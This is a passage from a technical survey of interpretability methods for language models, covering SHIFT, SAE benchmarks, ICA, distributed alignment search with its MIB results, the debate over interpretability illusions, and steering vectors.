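In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then inspected the SAE latents the classifier relied on and removed those related to gender. They call this method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming.

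The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that gives each person's profession and gender. A classifier that uses only gender makes no mistakes on the training set. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the same classifier would get half of them wrong.

Most methods for removing a spurious cue need some labelled examples in which the cue and the signal disagree. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that works without them, because such examples may not exist. For instance, the data for two classes may come from two different sources. They were also thinking about the training of advanced AI systems. If people can judge only the easier cases, the overseer's approval and good behaviour may predict the reward equally well on every training example.

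### How SHIFT works

1. Run the language model on each biography, average the residual stream at one layer over all tokens, and train a logistic regression on the averages.
2. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training set, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
3. Look at the texts on which each of these latents is most active and at the words it makes the model more likely to write. Mark the latents that are irrelevant to the task.
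4. Set the marked latents to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the logistic regression on the same training set, using activations from the edited model.

The SAEs cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and in Pythia-70M also the token embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The effect of a latent a on a biography x is

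effect(a) = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y|x)

and C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every latent. Marks and colleagues approximate it with Integrated Gradients, averaging over ten points between the latent's actual value and zero. They keep the SAE's reconstruction error in the model throughout, so zeroing a latent changes nothing else at that point.

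This procedure selected 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant. One of the latents they removed responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". One they kept responded to nursing terms such as "RN". They had built the dataset themselves, so they knew which cue to expect.

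Retraining on the same biased data helps because, with the gender latents removed, profession is the main thing left that fits the labels. The repair in the earlier two-dimensional example worked the same way.

### Results on balanced data

In the table below, "gender" is how often the predictions match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

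| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
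| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining came within three points of the oracle on the worst group in Pythia and within a fraction of a point in Gemma. But the original Gemma classifier generalized worse than a typical one. Many layers did equally well on the training distribution, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the layer whose classifier generalized worst, which left the most room for improvement.

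Concept bottleneck probing builds a small basis by hand. Marks and colleagues chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". They took the model's activation on each word and subtracted the mean of the 20 activations. They then represented each biography by its cosine similarities to the resulting vectors and trained a logistic regression on them. This requires some idea of what the task is about, but no SAE or inspection of latents. In Gemma it raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 86.7%, most of the improvement that SHIFT achieved. In Pythia it fell much further short of SHIFT.

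### What the dictionary adds and what the person adds

The next comparison uses the same latents and changes only how they are selected. Ablating random latents had no effect. Before retraining, ablating the latents that the researchers marked as irrelevant gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% in Pythia and 50.0% in Gemma. Ablating those that contributed most to gender classification on the balanced data gave 62.9% and 56.7%. Human judgement supplied the knowledge that gender is irrelevant, which the training data lacked, and was about as good as labels that separate gender from profession.

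To compare the bases, we can keep the balanced labels and replace latents with neurons, which lowers worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 41.5% in Pythia and from 56.7% to 5.6% in Gemma. Comparing the neuron results with SHIFT's 89.0% and 92.9% wouldn't be fair, because Marks and colleagues didn't retrain the classifier after ablating neurons.

Their explanation is that the neurons most involved in classifying gender are also useful for classifying profession. If a neuron's value is roughly

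α · (gender) + β · (profession),

then fixing it at its mean removes both terms. A latent whose direction carries only gender can go without taking profession with it. In Pythia, ablating the neurons at least moved the classifier in the right direction. In Gemma it became slightly worse at profession and slightly more dependent on gender than before.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It removes equal numbers of neurons and latents, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, but a concept may occupy many more neurons than latents. In the same work, about 100 latents and error terms explained most of Pythia's subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained half of it. For Gemma, the numbers were about 500 and 50,000. So 43 neurons may be too few to remove gender, regardless of what other information they carry. Marks and colleagues also used different ablations, setting neurons to their mean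 and latents to zero. In Gemma, they left in place the latents that respond mainly to the token at the start of each text. These latents had large effects but no readable meaning.

The choice of neurons also matters. The neurons in this experiment are coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits with MLP activations than with MLP outputs, so MLP activations might also separate gender from profession better.

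Marks and colleagues had also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, with a person selecting them, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to sentences with capital letters or numbers, so they couldn't tell whether it had to do with gender or profession. They also asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable Pythia's units were from 0 to 100. The neurons most relevant to this task averaged 36.0 and the latents 81.5. The dictionary therefore helped both because its units were better separated, even when selected using labels, and because a person could interpret them well enough to select them without labels.

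### Deleting the gendered words

Critics later argued that Bias in Bios is too easy a test to show that SAEs are useful, because the gender cue consists largely of a few words. Ten of the 55 latents that SHIFT removed from Pythia belong to the SAE on the token embeddings, where activations depend only on the current token. Ablating just these ten, without retraining, gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the results for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

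The critics then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, without changing the model. A linear probe on layer 1 of Pythia, trained on the biased set, reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, the probe reached only 86.5% accuracy, so deletion matches SHIFT only with a suitable choice of layer. In a different model, a probe trained on the averaged token embeddings of biased biographies without the gendered words reached 92.7% accuracy without using any of the model's layers.

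Marks accepted the criticism. He thought the experiment had shown that SHIFT works as intended, because the ablations remove enough information about gender that retraining doesn't bring the bias back, but not that SHIFT outperforms simpler methods. He also wasn't confident that SHIFT would work on cues that have no word list, since it may have succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting words. The Gemma experiment is slight evidence against that worry, because it used no SAE on the embeddings and still reached 92.9% on the worst group. The evidence is only slight because a latent in a later layer can also be little more than a detector for the word "she".

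Marks did see one advantage for SHIFT. Deleting words requires knowing the cue beforehand, while a person who inspects the latents may discover a cue that nobody suspected. This matters most when no labels separate the two cues, which is the situation that motivated the method. Deleting a list of words would not separate what overseers approve of from what is good. The critics proposed testing SHIFT on something closer to that problem, such as separating flattery from correctness in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

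### Turning the experiment into a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, made SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. They rank latents by an attribution score,

I(a) = (d_a · P)(ā_pos − ā_neg),

where d_a is the latent's direction, P is the weight vector of a probe, and ā_pos and ā_neg are the latent's mean values on examples with and without the concept. A latent scores highly if it differs between the two classes and its direction affects the probe. A language model can then take the person's place by reading the texts that activate each latent and rating how closely it relates to each concept. Its agreement with other ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

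The SAEs that scored well when the language model filtered the latents mostly also scored well without the filter, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of scores. The differences between SAEs on this test thus come mostly from the dictionaries and the attribution scores.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, went further and left the judge out. Their spurious correlation removal test (SCR) selects the latents with the highest attribution to a probe trained on the cue itself. It covers four pairs of professions with gender as the cue and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews with sentiment as the cue. The score is

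SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased),

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data. A score of 1 means that the ablation recovers everything the spurious correlation cost. Applying the formula to the earlier table, the latents chosen with balanced labels score 0.86 in Pythia and 0.48 in Gemma, and the neurons score 0.44 and −0.10.

SCR evaluates a dictionary without any human selection, but it requires labels for the cue. SHIFT was attractive because it did not need those labels, and someone who has them could erase gender from the activations directly. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that SCR also does not retrain the biased probe after the ablation. Retraining raised SHIFT's accuracy in Gemma from 76.0% to 95.0%, so SCR can give a poor score to a dictionary that would work well in practice.

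Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need two correlated labels. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and ablates the latents most relevant to one class at a time. The score is

TPP = (mean drop in accuracy of the targeted probes) − (mean drop in accuracy of the other probes).

If ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, that class contributes 0.23. TPP therefore measures side effects on probes, but not the edit's effect on the text the model writes.

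In *SAEBench*, most types of SAE did worse on SCR as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits a concept into narrower pieces, so ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of it. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow latents together by training nested dictionaries.

### Problems with the benchmark

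These scores should be interpreted with caution. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested them on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and constructed a perfect dictionary with 4,096 of the true directions and their exact values. With ten latents ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs got a higher SCR score than the perfect dictionary. With 500 ablated, SCR scores correlated at −0.64 with how well the dictionaries matched the true directions, so better dictionaries tended to score worse.

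A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the cue, but the test removes ten. The other nine may include something the classifier needs.

TPP did no better. With ten latents ablated, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the quality of the match. On one Gemma SAE with 50 latents ablated, TPP scores from different random seeds had a standard deviation equal to 23% of their mean. For SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma-2-2B, both tests' scores fell during training when 500 latents were ablated, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

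That mostly doesn't affect the argument from SHIFT, since Marks and colleagues measured accuracy on balanced data and didn't need a score for the dictionary. But we can learn very little from a small difference in SCR or TPP between two bases. Sparse probing was much more reliable in the audit, especially the version that used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Independent components as another basis

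SAEBench's sparse probing test also shows that probes do poorly when limited to a few of the residual stream's own coordinates. They reached an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE did clearly better. These results don't show that a better basis must be a large sparse dictionary. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested a much older method, independent component analysis (ICA).

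ICA looks for directions along which the data are as far as possible from a normal distribution. The idea is that a direction for one concept should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few, while a random mixture of many concepts looks roughly normal. Liu and Han proceed as follows:

1. Divide each activation by its length. This limits the influence of massive activations, which otherwise often keep the method from converging.
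2. Subtract the mean and whiten the data, which means rescaling the principal components so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Call the result z.
3. Find the rotation W that maximizes the average of Σⱼ log cosh(sⱼ), where s = Wz.

After step 2, all directions have the same variance, so PCA cannot distinguish them, but ICA still can. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ICA would find the diagonals from unlabelled data in which signal and cue vary independently, although neither PCA nor a sparsity penalty does.

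Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Training each *Gemma Scope* SAE took thousands of times as many. ICA returns at most one component per dimension, and the fit doesn't always succeed with that many. In GPT-2, standard ICA on the raw activations converged on 2 of 12 layers. Normalizing the activations' lengths and tolerating a few unstable components raised this to 10. For some difficult layers, Liu and Han had to use half the full number of components or fewer.

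They then ran sparse probing on two layers of each model. They split every component into a positive and a negative side so that a probe could select either. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. In Gemma, it also beat Matryoshka SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries.

ICA's advantage over PCA is unusually good evidence about the effect of the basis itself. When ICA keeps every component, its coordinates are a rotation of the whitened principal components, so both sets of coordinates contain the same information apart from the length normalization. The selection rule and the labels are also the same. The two methods differ in which directions serve as coordinates, and this mattered when a probe could use only a few of them. A dense probe could have used either set equally well. However, the test examples came from the same datasets as the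 training examples, so the result doesn't show whether ICA probes hold up better under distribution shift.

On TPP, Liu and Han compared ICA only with SAEs. ICA scored higher when the test ablated a small or medium number of components, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it as the number grew. One would expect this from a compact basis, because each component holds a larger share of the information and ablating hundreds of them does broad damage. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and don't rely on TPP alone.

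ICA components also seem readable enough for a person to choose among them. Annotators examined 50 random components from each model and found a usable label for 142 of the 150, with high confidence for 127. A second expert wrote new prompts that should or shouldn't activate each of the 127, and found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. The labels ranged from single words, such as "after", to broader patterns, such as video-game discussion or references to a spokesperson. One component of the Gemma model, labelled "female-centered narrative", is the kind of component SHIFT would remove. Running SHIFT with ICA components would show whether it needs a sparse dictionary or only coordinates that a person can understand.

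## Swapping one variable inside a language model

Deleting latents, as SHIFT does, shows whether a model can do without some information. A more demanding test is to change the value of that information and check that the model's answer changes exactly as it should. To do this, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of the activation from one run into the other, a procedure called an interchange intervention or activation patching. This procedure is useful for comparing bases because the choice of basis limits which parts of an activation researchers can copy.

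### One pair of sums

*MIB* illustrates the procedure with addition. The base prompt is "17+25=" and the counterfactual prompt, which supplies the new value, is "30+47=". Someone adding 17 and 25 by hand starts with 7 + 5 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1. In 30 + 47, the last digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.

If the model adds in the same way, some part of its activation should hold the carry. Suppose we copy that part from the second run into the first and leave everything else alone. The tens digit should now be 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the last digit should still be 2, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

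Wrong answers also help show what the edit changed. If the model still answers 42, the copied part had no effect. An answer of 77 suggests that we copied the whole sum, and an answer of 72 suggests that we copied the finished tens digit instead of the carry. A successful edit changes one variable and leaves the others alone, so the test also measures side effects. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the edited model gives the same answer as the hypothesised algorithm after the same swap.

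The RAVEL benchmark applies this idea to facts about cities. If we copy only the country from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. *HyperDAS* (2025) describes two RAVEL scores. "Cause" is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute, and "Iso" is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. *MIB* combines both in one score by asking about the targeted attribute in half of the prompts and about another attribute in the rest. It also drops prompts that the model gets wrong without any edit, so an edit with no effect would score about 50%.

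These tests detect only some side effects. RAVEL would show whether changing the country also changed the language, but not whether the edit made the model worse at writing a paragraph about Paris.

### Choosing what to copy

Copying the whole activation is the same edit in every basis. To copy less, one has to choose a subspace or a set of coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns a subspace from examples:

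1. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k, and start with k random directions at right angles to one another.
2. For each training pair, copy the part of the activation that lies along these directions. If h_b is the base activation, h_c the counterfactual one and V the matrix with the directions as its columns, the edited activation is h_b + VVᵀ(h_c − h_b).
3. Compare the model's output with the answer that the algorithm predicts, such as 32 in the example.
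4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce the difference, keeping them at right angles and leaving the model's weights unchanged.

The researcher normally sets k, the number of dimensions. Boundless DAS, a later version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the directions.

For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, *MIB* keeps the directions fixed and learns a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. Training pushes each number toward 0, which keeps the base value, or 1, which copies the counterfactual value. *MIB* trains the mask with the same kind of supervision as DAS.

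Rotating the activations doesn't affect DAS, since every subspace has an exact counterpart in the rotated coordinates, but it does change which subspaces a mask can select. DAS can find the subspace spanned by any set of k neurons, using the same k, so an advantage of DAS over a neuron mask reflects its freedom to fit directions to the labels. Comparing masks on different coordinates is a better test of the bases themselves.

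SAE latents have an extra handicap in this comparison. With mask m and the notation used earlier, the edited activation is

h_b + W_dec[m ⊙ (f(h_c) − f(h_b))],

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. *MIB* adds the base prompt's reconstruction error back, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its base value even if the mask selects every latent.

### Results across tasks

Two of *MIB*'s tasks use multiple-choice questions. In MCQA, the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it, while ARC (Easy) consists of school science questions. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, and the counterfactual labels them E, Z, F and L, with the third one correct. Copying the position from the counterfactual should make the model answer C, the third letter in the base prompt,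 while copying the letter should make it answer F.

The table shows percentages averaged over layers, using the better of the tested token positions at each layer.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA: position | Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 | 60 | 54 | – | 49 |
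| MCQA: letter | Gemma-2 2B | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 86 | 46 | 22 | – | 35 |
| ARC: position | Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| ARC: letter | Gemma-2 2B | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Addition: carry | Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
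| RAVEL: continent | Gemma-2 2B | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| RAVEL: country | Gemma-2 2B | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| RAVEL: language | Gemma-2 2B | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

DAS has the best average in every row except the carry in Gemma, where all methods are close to chance. Neurons beat SAE latents in all 16 rows that include both. This is surprising if a dictionary is supposed to give each variable its own coordinates, and it is the opposite of the result for the gender cue. One difference is that the gender test removed equal numbers of neurons and latents, while these masks could select any number of coordinates. *MIB* doesn't include a mask on randomly rotated coordinates, so the table can't show whether neurons work better than any other complete set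 of coordinates would.

Small differences in the table aren't reliable. In an earlier version of the results, the Gemma averages for position in MCQA were in the same order as in the table: 79 for DAS, 56 for neurons, 55 for PCA, 48 for SAE latents and 43 for the whole activation. But for Llama, PCA scored higher than neurons in the earlier version (65 to 57) and lower in the published one (53 to 66).

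PCA averages higher than neurons in only two rows, both for position in ARC. On MCQA it does much worse, which *MIB* attributes to the small training set. MCQA has 110 training questions, compared with 2,251 for ARC (Easy). PCA can't find more directions than it has training activations, and Gemma's residual stream has more than 2,000 dimensions.

The letter results support this explanation. A mask over a complete basis can copy the whole activation by selecting every coordinate, so a well-trained mask should do at least about as well as a full copy. On the letter in MCQA, PCA averages below the full copy in all three models, which suggests that the PCA components left out something important.

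The same argument applies to SAE latents. For position in MCQA, they reach 65% in Gemma, compared with 77% for the whole activation and 84% for neurons, each at its best layer. Selecting all latents would copy everything the SAE can reconstruct, so the low score points to information in the reconstruction error or a badly trained mask, in addition to any problem with the directions.

Layer averages are also higher for methods that work across many layers. In Qwen, DAS averages 78% on position and neurons average 60%, but both reach at least 99% at their best layer, as does the whole activation. Copying the letter is trivial at the end of the model, because the final activation at the last token determines the next word. Someone who needs only one working edit may care more about the best layer than the average.

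The RAVEL scores look weaker given that an edit with no effect would get 50%. For a city's country, SAE latents average no better than that in either model, and DAS averages only 7 or 8 points above 50%. At its best layer, DAS reaches 67% in Gemma and 64% in Llama.

*MIB* also tests indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct answer is the name that isn't repeated, in this case Mary. Here the score is the squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name over the other after the swap, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, the errors are 2.20 for DAS, 2.22 for neurons, 2.24 for PCA and 2.45 for whole attention-head outputs. For the name itself, they are 2.08, 2.35, 2.33 and 2.82, in the same order. The choice of coordinates matters little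 for position and more for the name.

### A carry that was probably a tens digit

An edit with no effect would get about a quarter of the addition pairs right, because half of the pairs use random sums, for which the carry stays the same half the time, and the other half always require the carry to change. Gemma's scores of 29% to 33% are therefore close to what an edit with no effect would get. Llama does somewhat better, perhaps because it represents a multi-digit number as one token while Gemma splits it into digits.

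Even Llama's success is doubtful. DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers when the two sums differed only in the carry, such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. But in this pair, copying either the carry or the finished tens digit from the second sum into the first changes 92 to 82, so a successful edit doesn't show which one DAS found. The answers differ for 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, where copying the carry gives 32 and copying the tens digit gives 72. On random pairs, where the tens digit does not reveal the carry, the edits failed completely.

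The learned subspace probably followed the tens digit, a spurious cue for the carry. Better coordinates alone wouldn't have helped, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. These models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it in a form no linear subspace can isolate. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team later improved on the *MIB* results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

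### How new are the test examples?

*MIB* tests every method on held-out examples, but most of them come from the same distribution as the training examples. The addition problems use the same six sentence templates throughout. MCQA always asks about the colour of an object, and ARC keeps the original dataset's train/test split. In RAVEL, half of the counterfactual prompts are ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. Swaps from these are harder, but the task includes such sentences by design, so they aren't a new distribution. IOI comes closest to a distribution shift because its splits use different templates, names and objects, though the sentences still have the same structure.

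The table therefore doesn't show which basis gives edits that generalize out of distribution. A method that does much better here might lose its advantage on unfamiliar prompts, and DAS has the most freedom to fit its training pairs. With 16 directions for position in Gemma, it learns 16 numbers for every one a neuron mask learns.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies how models choose between two values when the prompt assigns them to different "mental spaces", such as the scene in a painting. On held-out examples in Qwen2.5-3B, a single DAS direction switched the answer to the other space's value 96% of the time on average. The difference-in-means direction did so 59% of the time and a random direction 56%, so the labels were useful only when training directly targeted the model's output. Subspaces trained on one type of prompt worked nearly as well on the other types,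 except that those trained on paintings transferred less well. A supervised subspace can therefore still work when the wording changes, but the paper doesn't compare DAS with masks on neurons or latents under that change.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses variables located by DAS to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. This is an application of reading activations, and a subspace that predicts behaviour well isn't necessarily safe to edit.

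### Can a swap create the mechanism it finds?

Because DAS searches for any subspace that changes the output correctly, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their example is a small network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third:

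- The first entry follows the input but has no connection to the output.
- The second entry can change the output but is always zero.
- The third entry carries the signal.

Let the base input be 1 and the counterfactual input 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third entry into the base activation gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. We can also swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this projection to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap works equally well, although it doesn't change the third entry, which carries the signal. It uses the variation in the disconnected first entry to activate the dormant second one.

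Such a swap may fail on new prompts if it depends on a correlation in the training data. Suppose the first entry held a different cue that happened to equal x in training. On new prompts where the cue is 1 in both runs, the difference between the activations would be (0, 0, 4). The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 would do nothing, while copying the third entry would still work. Two edits with identical training scores could therefore generalize very differently.

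Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on IOI. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and contributes almost nothing. The researchers trained one DAS direction in that MLP's activations and another in the residual stream, then swapped position information to make the model give the repeated name a higher probability than the other name.

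| What they copied | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now scores the wrong name higher on average. Copying the whole MLP activation has no useful effect, but copying one direction of it removes almost half of the score difference between the names. The MLP has 3,072 activations and only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the activation space is disconnected from the output. This makes many combinations like the one in the small network possible. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar check, and Makelov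 and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of position.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such subspaces to be facts about how the network distributes information.

One of Wu and colleagues' objections is that faithful directions also fail the test for illusions. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the swap still works. Removing that part from the direction for the small network's third entry, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this faithful direction fails the test.

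However, this calculation keeps the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test swaps the subspace that the vector spans, which requires scaling the vector to unit length. The output is then 5, and the faithful direction passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden activation, and what remains of each vector is a multiple of that direction. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the network's hidden layer would give the "illusory" direction the role of the third entry. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

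Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that changing 4.2% of answers is a failure to find the variable. They got similar results, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the other measure can exaggerate, since lowering the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50%. That is true, but GPT-2 starts from average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Removing 46.7% of this preference, measured in log-odds, lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. The MLP direction has a real effect, though it is too weak to change most answers by itself.

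Wu and colleagues' strongest objection is to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, and Wu and colleagues expect it to fail on other facts. They recommend training DAS on many pairs and testing it on different ones. This rules out memorised answers, but it rules out a dormant path only if the correlation that path relies on doesn't hold in the test pairs.

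The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores position and disagree mostly over what to call the weaker MLP effect. Their work suggests two checks. Copying the whole activation shows whether a component normally has any influence, and working in the residual stream avoids the large disconnected space inside an MLP. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) adds another safeguard by dividing the activation into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, without optimizing the effect of a swap. In the small network, the first and third entries always move together, so this criterion would not separate them as the illusory swap requires.

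A perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace contains. The original DAS paper found a perfect alignment for whether one word entails another, but the subspace consisted of smaller parts that represented the words' identities. The paper's subspace for whether two things are equal didn't split this way. Editing the entailment subspace may therefore replace the words themselves, with side effects that a test of entailment alone wouldn't reveal.

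### Rebuilding a subspace from a few latents

A DAS subspace is useful for one variable, whereas an SAE provides the same coordinates for every variable. If a few SAE latents could reproduce what a DAS subspace does, they would combine the accuracy of DAS with reusable, readable units. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* measures how often this is possible. Its method, causal sparse distillation, starts with a working DAS subspace and a fixed SAE. It then trains a swap restricted to a few latents to reproduce the effects of the DAS swap, and reports how much of the DAS swap's performance remains.

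In synthetic tests with known answers, the method recovered the correct latents exactly, despite distractors correlated with them. A learned mask and selection by difference in means both failed. Some of the weakness of SAE latents in *MIB* may therefore come from the learned mask.

Results in real models varied. On multiple-choice questions, the selected latents reproduced the DAS swap at some sites and random latents did not, so the effect depended on which latents were selected. On RAVEL, random sets of the same size sometimes did as well as the selected latents. At one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS worked but a small set of latents couldn't reproduce its effect.

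Random latents could succeed because the directions in a dictionary overlap. A set of latents may together cover much of a subspace even if none of them represents the variable. In that case, high recovery shows that the dictionary can express the edit, but it gives no reason to believe the labels on the chosen latents. Identifying which latents hold a city's country therefore requires comparing their score with that of random latents.

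The companion work, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, examines why recovery differs between sites. It predicts recovery from two properties of the SAE's directions that can be calculated before training the sparse swap: how closely the best-matching directions align with the DAS subspace, and the stable rank, which measures how evenly the directions spread over different dimensions. Together they explained 89% of the variation in recovery across Gemma and Qwen sites when predicting each site from the others, and 80% when predicting each model from the others. Model size alone predicted recovery worse than guessing the average. Whether a dictionary is a good basis for an edit therefore depends on the variable, the layer and the SAE, and a good result at one site is weak evidence about another.

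## Steering output toward a concept

Swapping a variable requires a second prompt to supply the new value. Steering doesn't, because researchers compute the vector v in advance. They usually add it at every token, so that h becomes

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The vector can be a difference in means, a probe's weights, a principal component, the direction of an SAE latent or the result of training. With an SAE, one can also clamp a latent, which means holding its value at α whatever the text. If the latent had the value z and has the direction d, clamping changes h to h + (α − z)d, so the push is larger when the concept is absent.

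Adding a given vector has the same effect in every basis, so steering experiments compare ways of finding the steering vector v. Two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much of the concept they bring into the text, and the weaker one will usually seem to have fewer side effects. A fair test adjusts the steering strength α until both vectors have the same effect on the target concept, then compares their side effects, but few published comparisons do exactly this.

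### The same directions on three tests

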